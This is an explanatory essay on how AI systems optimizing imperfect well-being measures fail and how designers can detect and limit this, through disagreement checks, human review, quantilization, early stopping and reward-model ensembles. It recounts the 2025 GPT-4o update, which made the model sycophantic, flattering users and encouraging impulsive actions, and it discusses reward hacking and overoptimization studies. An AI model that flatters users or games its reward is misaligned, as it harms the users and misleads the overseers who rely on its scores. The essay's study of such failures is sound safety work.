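Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, replies to Yudkowsky that a system becomes certain of a badly wrong goal only if its designers gave the right goal a probability of zero at the start. Otherwise it will keep asking permission unless it already knows what the person will decide. Even if the right goal is missing, he adds, a very close one might still give people 99.9% of the benefit, which is probably much better than they could do alone. Yudkowsky answers that every learning rule anyone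 currently knows how to write would settle on a goal far from what people value. He argues that even a perfect rule would produce a system that does the right thing but that people could not correct.

According to the blog post, the crux is whether the system could end up with a wrong model of what people want that can't be corrected. For well-being measures, this seems likely if the designer treats their average as well-being plus random noise. More readings would then remove nearly all of the system's uncertainty but leave the error of 4 on the drug unchanged. If the model also allows for a shared error, the uncertainty remains however many readings the system gets. A person with separate evidence could reduce it, so the system would still have a reason to ask.

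Another reply is to make deference independent of uncertainty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an agent five separate goals in strict priority order: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, having little impact, and finally its task. Nayebi claims that this is the first complete formal solution for the off-switch game, with guarantees that extend to several rounds and to partly hidden information. The disagreement trigger could likewise be a fixed rule that applies however confident the system is. But the system would then defer even to people who choose worse than it does. In the example at the start of this section, deferring to someone who errs half the time would reduce the expected value from 0.2 to 0.1.

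### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, when its measures conflicted with the judgement of some of its staff. It finished rolling out the update on 25 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

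The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI had three relevant kinds of evidence:

- Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared datasets, generally looked good.
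- In A/B tests, which compare versions on a small number of real users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI considered withholding the update because of the testers' concerns but launched it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

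A disagreement check that included the testers' opinions might have flagged the conflict here. But such a check only ensures that someone looks at the conflict, and OpenAI's decision-makers had already done so. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) says he thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers.

The two favourable results may also have been weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings along with other data, and the update had trained the model on similar ratings. A model that learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and testing, so the A/B tests partly repeated the training signal. The testers' judgement was more independent of that signal, although their complaint was vague. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar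 doubts about updates that turned out well, so its account can't show how many false alarms it would face if it always acted on those doubts.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to the release process, improve its other evaluations, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would announce smaller updates too, and explain their known limitations.

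OpenAI acted on at least one of these promises when it published results from sycophancy tests with the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. The promise to block a launch based on testers' judgment is the most important for handing decisions to a person. It is also the hardest for outsiders to verify, because a cancelled update usually leaves no public record.

### Air France Flight 447

OpenAI's staff had time to discuss their decision, but a person who takes over from a machine in an emergency may have only seconds. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night when ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections.

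In the Perpignan crash, two frozen sensors probably agreed with each other. On Flight 447, the computers detected that the airspeed readings were unreliable and handed control to the pilots, as designed. The captain had left the cockpit for a rest a few minutes earlier, so two co-pilots took over. Neither had trained for unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude or for flying the aircraft by hand there. Holding the existing pitch and engine power would have kept the plane roughly level. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed, lost speed and stalled.

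Correct airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but by then the crew no longer understood what the aircraft was doing. The stall warning added to the confusion. Once the measured speed fell very low, the computers rejected the data used for the warning, and it stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose enough to restart the warning. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

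The deferral rule depends on the person's expected loss at the moment of handover. A pilot who flies well after a briefing may still fly badly after a sudden alarm at night. A counsellor could likewise make a poor decision when told that a user's scores conflict, with no history and a minute to answer. A designer could make handover safer by having reviewers practise on realistic cases, telling them which measures conflict and since when, and having the system take a safe default action while they think. The silent stall warning is also a reason to tell reviewers when a measure has dropped out, because they can otherwise mistake a missing reading for the end of the problem.

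### Reviewers make mistakes too

Even a prepared reviewer with plenty of time can be wrong. In the check, their verdict counts as a fifth measure, with its own errors and some of the same errors as the other four. A reviewer who sees only a smiling user, a high mood rating and a calm pulse will repeat the system's mistakes. Asking the user may not help either, since people in OpenAI's tests liked the sycophantic model.

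Search can make such a reviewer much worse than their past record suggests. In the off-switch example, 60% of the options are good and 40% are harmful. Suppose the reviewer approves every good option and the quarter of the harmful options that look happy, and blocks the rest. The reviewer is then wrong on 10% of all options, and deferring to them is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5.

Now suppose a system trained to win approval learns to propose harmful options only when they look happy, while its proposals remain 60% good and 40% harmful. The reviewer then approves everything, so deferring is worth 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, the same as acting without asking. The reviewer's judgment hasn't changed, but their error rate has risen from 10% to 40%. A designer who measured the error rate before the training would overestimate the value of deferral.

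The most direct remedy is to give the reviewer evidence that the system has not optimized, such as the user's bank statements. The designer can also mix in cases with known outcomes and track how often the reviewer judges them correctly. These cases need to include harmful options that the current system has found, because harmful options chosen before training may be much easier to spot.

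## Switching to a safer policy or stopping

A reviewer may be asleep, overloaded or no better informed than the system, so a disagreement check also needs responses that work without a reviewer. The system can switch to a fallback policy, halt, or lower each option's score according to how much the measures disagree about it. This score penalty applies all the time, while a fallback or halt must be triggered.

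### Sampling from a trusted policy

The most cautious fallback is to imitate a policy that people already trust, such as a counsellor's usual practice. But imitation gives up anything the system could do better than the counsellor. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a compromise called quantilization. The abstract quoted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash.

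A quantilizer chooses an action in three steps:

1. It lists the actions that the trusted policy might take, with their probabilities.
2. It ranks them by predicted score and keeps the best ones, until together they make up a fraction *q* of the trusted policy's probability.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to the original probabilities.

The probabilities of the kept actions added up to *q* and now add up to 1, so each is 1/*q* times as likely as before. All other actions have a probability of zero. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm, so the new policy's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the trusted policy's. This holds even for kinds of harm nobody thought to measure.

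Suppose the counsellor chooses among 1,000 equally likely actions. One is the invented drug, 99 are steady help, and 900 are routine conversations whose score and true effect are both 0.2.

| Way of choosing | Chance of the drug | Average true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 0.1% | 0.28 |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 | 1% | 0.98 |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 | 10% | 0.80 |
| Highest score | 100% | −1 |

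With *q* = 0.1, the system picks from the top 100 actions, which are the drug and all the steady help. The drug is ten times as likely as under the counsellor, the maximum under the bound, but the average outcome is still much better than the counsellor's. A smaller *q* means harder optimization, which does more harm than good in this example.

Unlike the disagreement check, quantilization limits the damage from the drug even though all four measures agree. But if quantilization is only a fallback, it starts only when the check detects disagreement, which the drug never causes, so a designer who wants this protection has to quantilize all the time.

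The guarantee also depends on how safe the trusted policy is. If one in 1,000 of the counsellor's actions were fatal, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could make that one in 100. The bound weakens over a series of decisions. If a disaster takes three particular actions in a row and the system quantilizes each one separately, the disaster could become 1,000 times as likely. Quantilizing over whole plans restores the factor of ten, but then the system has to predict a score for every plan. A quantilizer also takes only actions that the trusted policy might take, so it can't try new treatments, though it also can't cause disasters that would require new actions.

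Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a more general case for limiting an optimizer. They study agents that pursue a fixed, outcome-based objective that approximates what the designer wants. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true goal. Simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results, but as with *q*, the right amount is difficult to know.

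### Planning for every goal the designer might have meant

A fallback can also be a more cautious way of planning. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the goal a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume the designer chose it because it led to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind. The system should then take seriously any other goal that would have led to the same behaviour in those situations.

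In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it where there is only grass and dirt, so her stated goal doesn't mention lava. A robot that follows the goal literally drives through lava the first time it reaches any. A robot that accounts for where Alice tested it can infer that a goal with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so she may have meant that one.

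Formally, for each possible true goal,

probability of the stated goal ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in testing),

where β is how good the designer is assumed to be at writing goals. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each true goal given the stated one. The system then plans to avoid actions whose value differs greatly between the probable goals. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes two ways to do this: maximize the reward under the worst of the probable goals, or compare each situation's reward with that of a fixed baseline. A common baseline is useful because adding 10 to every reward under one goal doesn't change what that goal recommends, but it can change which goal looks worst.

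One test in *Inverse Reward Design* is close to a disagreement check. It used robots with two sensors whose readings always matched during training. In the new setting, some squares registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. The stated goal relied on only one sensor, so a robot that followed it literally went to those squares. A more cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognized.

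Suppose the designer tested the system only on people whose four well-being measures rose and fell together. Those tests can't show how much weight each measure should have. If the system plans for the worst possible weighting, it values each option at its lowest score, because the worst weighting puts all the weight on the measure where the option scores lowest. Compulsive use is then valued at −0.5 and steady help at 0.8, so the system chooses steady help.

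No weighting of the four measures would rule out the drug. But the system might also record whether an option alters brain chemistry, which no option in the tests did. If the true goal could add or subtract up to 5 for this, the drug's value could be anywhere from −2 to 8, while steady help stays at 0.95. A system that plans for the worst case therefore avoids the drug. It would also refuse a harmless new medicine with a score of 2, because its value could be as low as −3. Cohen and Hutter's agent shows the same caution about anything new and has the same drawback.

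The protection depends on the system noticing that the drug is new in some relevant way. In some of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, the designer had built no detector for lava, and the robot still avoided it by reasoning from its raw observations. The tests used small grids with four types of terrain, so they don't show that a system could recognize an unfamiliar threat to someone's well-being.

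### When to stop training

A halt can mean that the system stops optimizing but continues to act. In reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding its behaviour, the equivalent is early stopping, which ends training before the proxy reward and the true reward diverge. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues worked out when to stop training in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

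They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. A reward is then a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. They measure the proxy's error as the angle between its direction and the true reward's. At 0 degrees, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy reward. If the angle between that direction and the one that raises the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too, at least at first. But an agent can't do everything at once, so the set of possible policies has flat boundaries. When training reaches a boundary, it continues along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and moving in that direction may lower the true reward.

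Suppose the designer knows that the proxy's angle is at most θ. If training is now moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, it could be moving at up to φ + θ to the true one. Once that sum exceeds 90 degrees, the true reward could be falling. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is proportional to the cosine of φ, so the rule is to stop when

gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the fastest possible gain.

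If θ is 30 degrees, training should stop once the proxy is rising at less than half its fastest possible rate. If θ is 60 degrees, training should stop much sooner, once the proxy is rising at less than 87% of that rate.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, such as grids and decision trees, where they knew both the proxy and the true reward. Across 30,400 data points, ordinary training made the true reward rise and then fall in 19.3% of cases. Early stopping prevented the fall every time. But it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as more training might worsen results on any goal within the angle. The loss tended to be smaller when the proxy was more accurate.

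Setting θ too large keeps the method safe but loses more reward, while setting it too small can give a result as bad as training without the rule. The designer therefore needs an upper limit on the proxy's error, but disagreement gives only a lower limit. If two measures of well-being are 40 degrees apart, at least one must be 20 degrees or more from the truth, but both could be much further away. Measures that always agree are 0 degrees apart, however large the error they share. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgement or another costly way of evaluating the true reward, which would be an anchor.

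Knowing only that proxies tend to fail is not enough, though Armstrong argues in *All I know is Goodhart* that it already helps. If we expect maximizing the proxy to be worse than some default policy, we can rule out many possible errors, and an agent that accounts for this won't simply maximize the proxy. A commenter replied with a case in which the true value is *x* + 2*y* but the agent measures only *x*. Both use the same resources, so *x* + *y* can't exceed 20. The agent starts with *x* at 2 and *y* at 10, for a true value of 22. Raising *x* to 10 uses up the spare resources and brings the true value to 30. After that, every gain in *x* reduces *y* by the same amount, and when *x* reaches 20 the true value is only 20.

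The best time to stop is when *x* is 10, but an agent couldn't work this out just from knowing that it was missing one factor. If the resources had been fully used at the start, it should never have begun. If they were unlimited, or if *y* were worth less than *x*, it should never stop.

### Whether stopping is harmless

The AI can also stop acting altogether. The off-switch game gives this a value of 0. Marklund and colleagues make a similar assumption in an example about an AI that writes software for an electricity grid, where the utility company keeps the value it had under human management if the AI does nothing. That is reasonable before anyone relies on the AI, but after several years the company may have lost the staff and skills to run the grid without it.

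Suppose continuing to optimize is worth +1 if the measures are right and −1 if there is a proxy failure. If the probability of failure is *p*, continuing is worth 1 − 2*p* on average.

| Value of halting | Halting is better when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 75% |
| −1 | Never |

Suppose an AI system sets a patient's painkiller dose. The patient's reported mood rises while a bodily signal worsens, and this disagreement sets off the alarm. If the system stops giving the drug, the patient may suffer withdrawal. If it keeps the dose fixed, the patient avoids withdrawal, but any harm from the current dose continues. Reducing the dose gradually may be best, but the system then has to keep acting and monitoring the patient for days after the alarm. A doctor should decide on such a plan before treatment starts, because the system can't safely invent one when its measures already conflict.

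Suppose a lonely user talks to a companion program more and more often while their mood ratings fall. The program may be causing the decline, for example through compulsive use, or it may be helping the user through a bad period, such as grief. Either way, the user will probably feel worse for a while if the program suddenly shuts down, so their mood over the next few days won't show whether shutting it down was right. The designer could instead stop the program from adapting to the user, keep conversations available, and give notice before any shutdown. This protects the user from further optimization but not from a habit that is already harmful.

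### A correction that fed the optimizer

A corrective step can also backfire if the optimizer keeps learning during the step. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign against late-night use on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos, most of them under 30 seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. It stopped raising the ranking for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

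Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the first group's use was 14.75% higher between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% higher overall. Only 18.5% of the first group had a reminder in their feed, compared with 2.3% of the second, so the effect on those who received one was much larger, with late-night use rising by an estimated 93% among people who received a reminder only because of the campaign.

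Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher, although the platform had stopped promoting the videos. Luo and colleagues infer that the recommender, the algorithm that selects each user's videos, had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The reminders supplied the missing data, which the recommender used to make the feed more engaging.

The changes in people's feeds support this explanation. Games, anime and other types of video that had often appeared alongside celebrity content took up a larger share, and videos about books took up a smaller one. Use of live streams, which the recommender for short videos doesn't control, didn't change. People also became more likely to watch what the platform showed them. If the reminders had simply advertised celebrity content, this increase should have followed the same pattern, but it didn't.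 Still, the researchers didn't observe the recommender's updates directly and can't rule out that the videos made people keener on the platform in general. They also didn't measure well-being, so the study shows that the campaign missed its aim but not that it made anyone worse off.

A fallback policy could have the same effect as the campaign, although the campaign was a reminder and not a fallback or a halt. A fallback makes the system do things it would otherwise rarely do, and people's reactions become new training data. If people's choice to keep using the system still counts towards its score, the system may learn from the fallback period how to keep them using it. The designer can prevent this by freezing the optimizer during the fallback and keeping the new data out of later training. Those data may be the best evidence about why the measures disagreed, so the designer should save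 them for people to examine.

### Penalizing disagreement

A penalty avoids any sudden switch. The system scores each option by its lowest measure, or subtracts some multiple of the disagreement from the mean, and then chooses the highest result. Here are three versions applied to the running example:

| Option | Lowest measure | Mean minus spread | Mean minus half the squared spread | True effect |
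|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady help | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.94 | +1 |
| Compulsive use | −0.5 | −0.60 | −0.16 | −1 |
| Grief support | −1.5 | −1.40 | −0.91 | +1 |
| Drug | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 |

All three versions choose the drug. Increasing the penalty makes no difference because the drug's spread is zero. Without the drug, all three choose steady help. They would also correct the result for the company that gives half the weight to the choice to continue. Subtracting the spread lowers the score for compulsive use from 1.5 to 0.15, and the score for steady help only from 1.0 to 0.89.

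Penalties therefore protect against an error in one or a few measures. They also lower the scores of options like grief support, which comes last in every version although it helps as much as steady help. A trigger would at least have brought grief support to someone's attention, which a penalty doesn't do.

Using the lowest measure lets a single faulty instrument determine the score. If a loose heart-rate sensor always reads −2, and nothing else reads lower, every option scores −2 and the system can't rank them. Subtracting the spread from the mean can make the system reject an improvement. An option that scores 1 on all four measures gets 1. An option that scores 1 on three measures and 2 on the fourth has a mean of 1.25 and a spread of 0.43, so it gets only 0.82, even though it is better on one measure and equal on the rest.

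In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of these methods on language models. They trained five reward models on identical data, varying only the random starting point and the order of the examples. They optimized a language model's answers for the average of the five scores, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. They treated a larger reward model's scores as the true quality of the answers.

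In one set of experiments, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. All three methods improved the final result by up to about 30% compared with using a single reward model. When the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the training data to imitate disagreement among human raters, the gain was up to about 75%. Much of the benefit therefore came from using several models. With the mislabelled data, the true score eventually fell under plain averaging, but not under the two methods with penalties.

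The penalties were less effective when Coste and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning. They reduced the eventual fall in the true score, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, preventing the fall required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. Like quantilization, this extra penalty keeps the system close to a starting policy and works whether or not the measures disagree.

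These models were small by current standards. The "truth" was also a reward model, so the experiment couldn't detect errors that all six reward models shared. Coste and colleagues also found that adding a fifth reward model helped little, which fits the evidence that models with the same pretraining tend to make the same mistakes.

In more recent work, Singha's gradual discount applies when human annotators disagree about the reward itself, as well as when models disagree. In tests with simulated annotators, the method reduced reward hacking, where an agent scores well without achieving the real goal, by 93.6% in the best case in simple grid worlds. It also kept safety violations near zero when 10% to 30% random noise was added to the annotations.

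Disagreement among annotators could reveal some problems that the four measures miss. Everyone in the experience machine scores 3 on every measure, but a hedonist annotator and an objective-list annotator would rate their lives differently, so the system would discount the reward. It wouldn't discount the reward for the drug if the annotators saw only the four scores, because they would have no reason to disagree.

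## Choosing the threshold

A penalty for disagreement needs no threshold, but a review, a fallback or a halt does. A low threshold triggers these responses for many harmless options, but raising it lets more proxy failures through. Medical screening tests involve the same trade-off and the same arithmetic.

### A worked example

Suppose a well-being system makes 1,000 decisions, and 2% of them are proxy failures. The trigger fires on 80% of the failures and on 5% of the other decisions. These numbers and the costs below are invented.

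| | Trigger fires | Trigger doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy failure | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No proxy failure | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms, about one in four, are real. The trigger raises no alarm for 95% of the harmless decisions, but there are 49 harmless decisions for every failure, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

Whether one in four is good enough depends on the losses from reviews and missed failures. Suppose a review means a loss of 5 and always corrects the failure, while a missed failure means a loss of 100. A review is then worth it when the probability of failure is above 5%, because 5% of 100 is 5. Decisions that trigger an alarm have a 25% chance of being failures, so someone should review them. The rest have a 0.4% chance, so the system can go ahead. Reviewing only the flagged decisions gives a total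 loss of 725, including the four missed failures, compared with 2,000 for reviewing nothing and 5,000 for reviewing everything.

The 5% rule applies to the decisions closest to the threshold, and the average alarm can be a poor guide to those. To compare thresholds, assume that disagreement follows two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless decisions and a higher one for failures. If the curves match the example, other thresholds give these results:

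| False-alarm rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 10 | 978 |
| 2% | 13 | 20 | 830 |
| 5% | 16 | 49 | 725 |
| 10% | 18 | 98 | 807 |
| 20% | 19 | 196 | 1,175 |

Lowering the threshold to raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10% adds about 51 alarms and catches fewer than two more failures. Only 3.4% of the added alarms are real, so they aren't worth reviewing. The share across all alarms at the 10% level is higher, about 15%, because it includes the alarms already raised at the 5% level.

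The break-even point also depends on the response. If reviewers corrected only half of the failures they saw, a review would be worthwhile only when the probability of failure exceeded 10%. If the system halted instead, and each halt cost 30, the probability would have to exceed 30%, and the average alarm in the example would not justify halting. A designer might therefore use one threshold for asking a person and a higher one for halting.

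### When fewer alarms are a bad sign

Now suppose the system starts offering options that affect mood, face, body and choices together, so the measures share more of their error. The detection rate falls to 30%, while the false-alarm rate stays at 5%. The trigger catches 6 failures and misses 14, and the total cost rises from 725 to 1,675.

A manager who sees only the alarms could mistake this for an improvement, because alarms have fallen from 65 to 55 and confirmed failures from 16 to 6. The record would look almost the same if detection were still 80% and actual failures had fallen from 20 to 7 or 8.

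The share of alarms that are real has also fallen, to 11%, but that clue can disappear if shared error has replaced separate error, because the measures may then also disagree less on harmless options. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, there would be about 20 false alarms and 6 real ones, so about one alarm in four would still be real.

Changing the threshold hardly helps, because the failures now look too much like ordinary decisions. Under the bell-curve assumption, the best threshold would reduce the cost only from 1,675 to about 1,655.

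To find out what has happened, the designer has to use an anchor to check some decisions that didn't fire the trigger. A random sample of 200 such decisions should contain about three failures if detection has collapsed, and will usually contain none if the system has improved. At 5 per review, the sample costs 1,000, more than the total cost of the working system in the first example. The designer could make such a check now and then, but probably not after every 1,000 decisions.

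### Checking the same person every day

A system that runs for months checks each person many times. If the false-alarm rate is 5% a day and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. Among 1,000 users with no proxy failures, about 785 would have at least one false alarm that month.

The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed error by the number of checks. A daily false-alarm rate of 0.17% keeps the chance of any false alarm over 30 days below 5%. But under the bell-curve assumption, this stricter threshold cuts detection on any one day from 80% to about 33%.

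Sequential testing, the branch of statistics for repeated looks at incoming data, offers better options. In a group sequential test, the designer fixes the number of looks in advance and sets a limit for each, so that the chance of a false alarm across all of them stays at 5%. Because each look includes the data from earlier looks, the limits can be less strict than if the 5% were simply divided among them. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) uses such tests, with ten looks, in simulations of product experiments at Spotify.

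Another method accumulates evidence and doesn't need a fixed number of looks. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it each day by

probability of the day's result if there is a failure / probability of that result if there isn't.

On a day when the daily trigger fires, the score is multiplied by 0.80 / 0.05, or 16. On a quiet day, it is multiplied by 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21. If the system responds only when the score reaches 20, the chance that it ever responds when there is no failure is at most 1 in 20, however many days it runs. From a starting score of 1, the trigger has to fire two days in a row to pass that threshold, because the first day raises the score to 16 and the second to 256.

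However, after ten quiet days, the score is so low that the daily trigger would have to fire seven days in a row before the system responded to a new failure. The designer can prevent this delay by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This gives up the lifetime guarantee, but if the system responds at a score of 1,000, false alarms are still at least 1,000 days apart on average, compared with 20 days for the daily trigger alone. In the example, the new rule would still catch about 80% of lasting failures within five days.

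These methods reduce only the false alarms caused by noise. Grief support makes the measures disagree every day for a good reason, so evidence of a problem would accumulate until the system responded. Someone would then need to record that the disagreement among this person's measures has an innocent explanation, or the alarm would keep recurring.

### Reviewers' time and late alarms

The cost rule assumes there are enough reviewers. If each of the 65 alarms takes 15 minutes, reviewing them all takes about 16 hours, or a full working day for two people. A single reviewer could handle about half of them in a day and, picking at random, would catch about 8 of the 20 failures. If the threshold were raised to the level with 2% false alarms, the same reviewer would catch 13 in about the same time. A second reviewer would still be worth hiring, because at these costs the other alarms are worth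 reviewing too.

Reviewers may also start to skim if they find that three out of four alarms are false. If the trigger works as well as before but a reviewer overlooks half of the real failures it flags, the two together catch only 8 of 20.

An alarm is also less valuable once the harm has happened. Lin and colleagues argue that the main trouble with AI agents is that their mistakes occur early, confidently and irreversibly, before a system-level check can catch them. A confidence score at the final step therefore comes too late. The 5% rule can take this into account:

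probability of failure needed = cost of review / (cost of failure × share of the harm still preventable).

If half of the harm is still preventable, a review is worthwhile only when the probability of failure is above 10%. If only a tenth is preventable, the probability must be above 50%. If the share is a twentieth or less, a review isn't worthwhile even when failure is certain.

The right balance between speed and certainty therefore depends on the option. Compulsive use does its harm over months, so waiting five days for more evidence adds little harm. The drug might do all its harm with the first dose, so the system has to compare predicted measures before it acts. Some measures also respond more slowly than others. A camera can score a face within seconds, but a pattern of returning to an app may take weeks to emerge, so the disagreement that identifies compulsive use might appear only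 after the habit has formed.

Average performance can hide such delays. Lin and colleagues followed agents for up to 50 steps and found that pooling all stages of a task hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later ones. The designer of a well-being system should measure how many failures the trigger detects in the first day, week and month, because a single detection rate counts early and late alarms equally.

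### A separate limit for each measure

Instead of one threshold on the spread, the designer can set limits on each measure. A floor fires the trigger if any measure falls too low, and a ceiling fires it if any measure rises too high. Here are a floor of −0.25 and a ceiling of 2 applied to the four options:

| Option | Spread above 1 | Any measure below −0.25 | Any measure above 2 | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
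| Steady help | No | No | No | +1 |
| Compulsive use | Yes | Yes | Yes | −1 |
| Grief support | Yes | Yes | No | +1 |
| Drug | No | No | Yes | −1 |

The floor gives the same results as the spread. The ceiling sorts all four options correctly, including the drug, because it doesn't depend on disagreement. A ceiling is meant to catch very high readings, which may lie beyond the range in which anyone has compared the measure with actual well-being. The result is partly luck, since the numbers are invented. A drug that scored 1.9 on every measure would pass, and an excellent treatment that scored 3 on every measure would cause a false alarm.

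Developers of language models already use floors. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a strict version, in which an answer earns a reward of 1 if it passes all of the separate tests for format, length and novelty, and 0 otherwise. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a less strict version, in which training maximizes one objective while keeping the others above set minimums.

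In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested limits on how far to optimize each measure. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. They treated an average of other automatic measures as a reply's true quality.

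When they trained the model on either reward alone, the true score rose and then fell. They call the reward's value at that peak its proxy point. The best combination of the two rewards they found differed from the two separate proxy points, which they attribute to correlation between the rewards. Limits that took both rewards into account worked better than limits set one at a time. A safe ceiling for reported mood may likewise depend on how high the other well-being measures are.

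The most successful method kept the model as close as possible to its original behaviour while bringing each reward to its limit. During training, it raised the weight on a reward that was below its limit and lowered the weight on one that was above. This gave better final results than ordinary training with fixed weights and remained more stable when training ran three times as long.

The limits had to be accurate. Setting them 10% too low made the true score level off early, and setting them 10% too high let training continue past the point where the rewards were useful. To find the limits, the researchers needed ten training runs and some access to the true score. They also tried a search that adjusted the limits within a single run, which saved a lot of computation but sometimes settled on a combination of limits that wasn't the best. These results come from one task, a small model and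 two rewards.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later reused the method with a single learned reward model, repeated the search for the proxy point several times and kept the most conservative result. This is sensible if overshooting does more harm than stopping early. But a ceiling, like early stopping, still requires comparing the reward with something closer to the truth.

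### Guardrail metrics

Companies that run online experiments have worked out how to divide error rates among several measures. Schultzberg and colleagues describe Spotify's rule for releasing a product change. A success metric is one that the change should improve, such as minutes of music played. A guardrail metric is one that must not get worse by more than a set margin, such as minutes of podcasts played. Spotify recommends a release only if all of these conditions hold:

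- At least one success metric is significantly better.
- Every guardrail metric passes a test showing that any decline is smaller than its margin.
- No metric is significantly worse.
- No test of the experiment's own quality fails, such as a check that the groups have the expected sizes.

The first two conditions need different corrections. Each additional success metric adds another chance of an improvement by luck, so Schultzberg and colleagues divide the false-positive rate among the success metrics. Guardrails don't need that correction. If podcast listening really has fallen by the full margin, the change can be wrongly approved only if the podcast test passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other guardrails there are.

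Guardrails can block a harmless change, because one failed test is enough to block it. If each of ten independent guardrails has an 80% chance of passing when nothing is wrong, the chance that all ten pass is 0.8¹⁰, or less than 11%. The designer should therefore divide the allowed rate of wrong blocks among the tests. With four well-being guardrails, one success metric and a 20% limit, each test gets 4%, so it needs enough data to pass 96% of the time when it should.

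In the simulations, which used five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent, the rule was meant to approve a good change at least 80% of the time. Without corrections, it did so only 26% of the time. Dividing only the false-positive rate raised this to 32%, and correcting both kinds of error raised it to 86%.

Correlation has opposite effects on guardrails and on a disagreement check. Correlated guardrails cause fewer wrong blocks because they tend to pass together. When all the metrics had a correlation of 0.99, the uncorrected guardrails all passed 77% of the time, compared with 33% when the metrics were independent. But if the correlation comes from shared error, the guardrails also tend to pass together when they should all fail.

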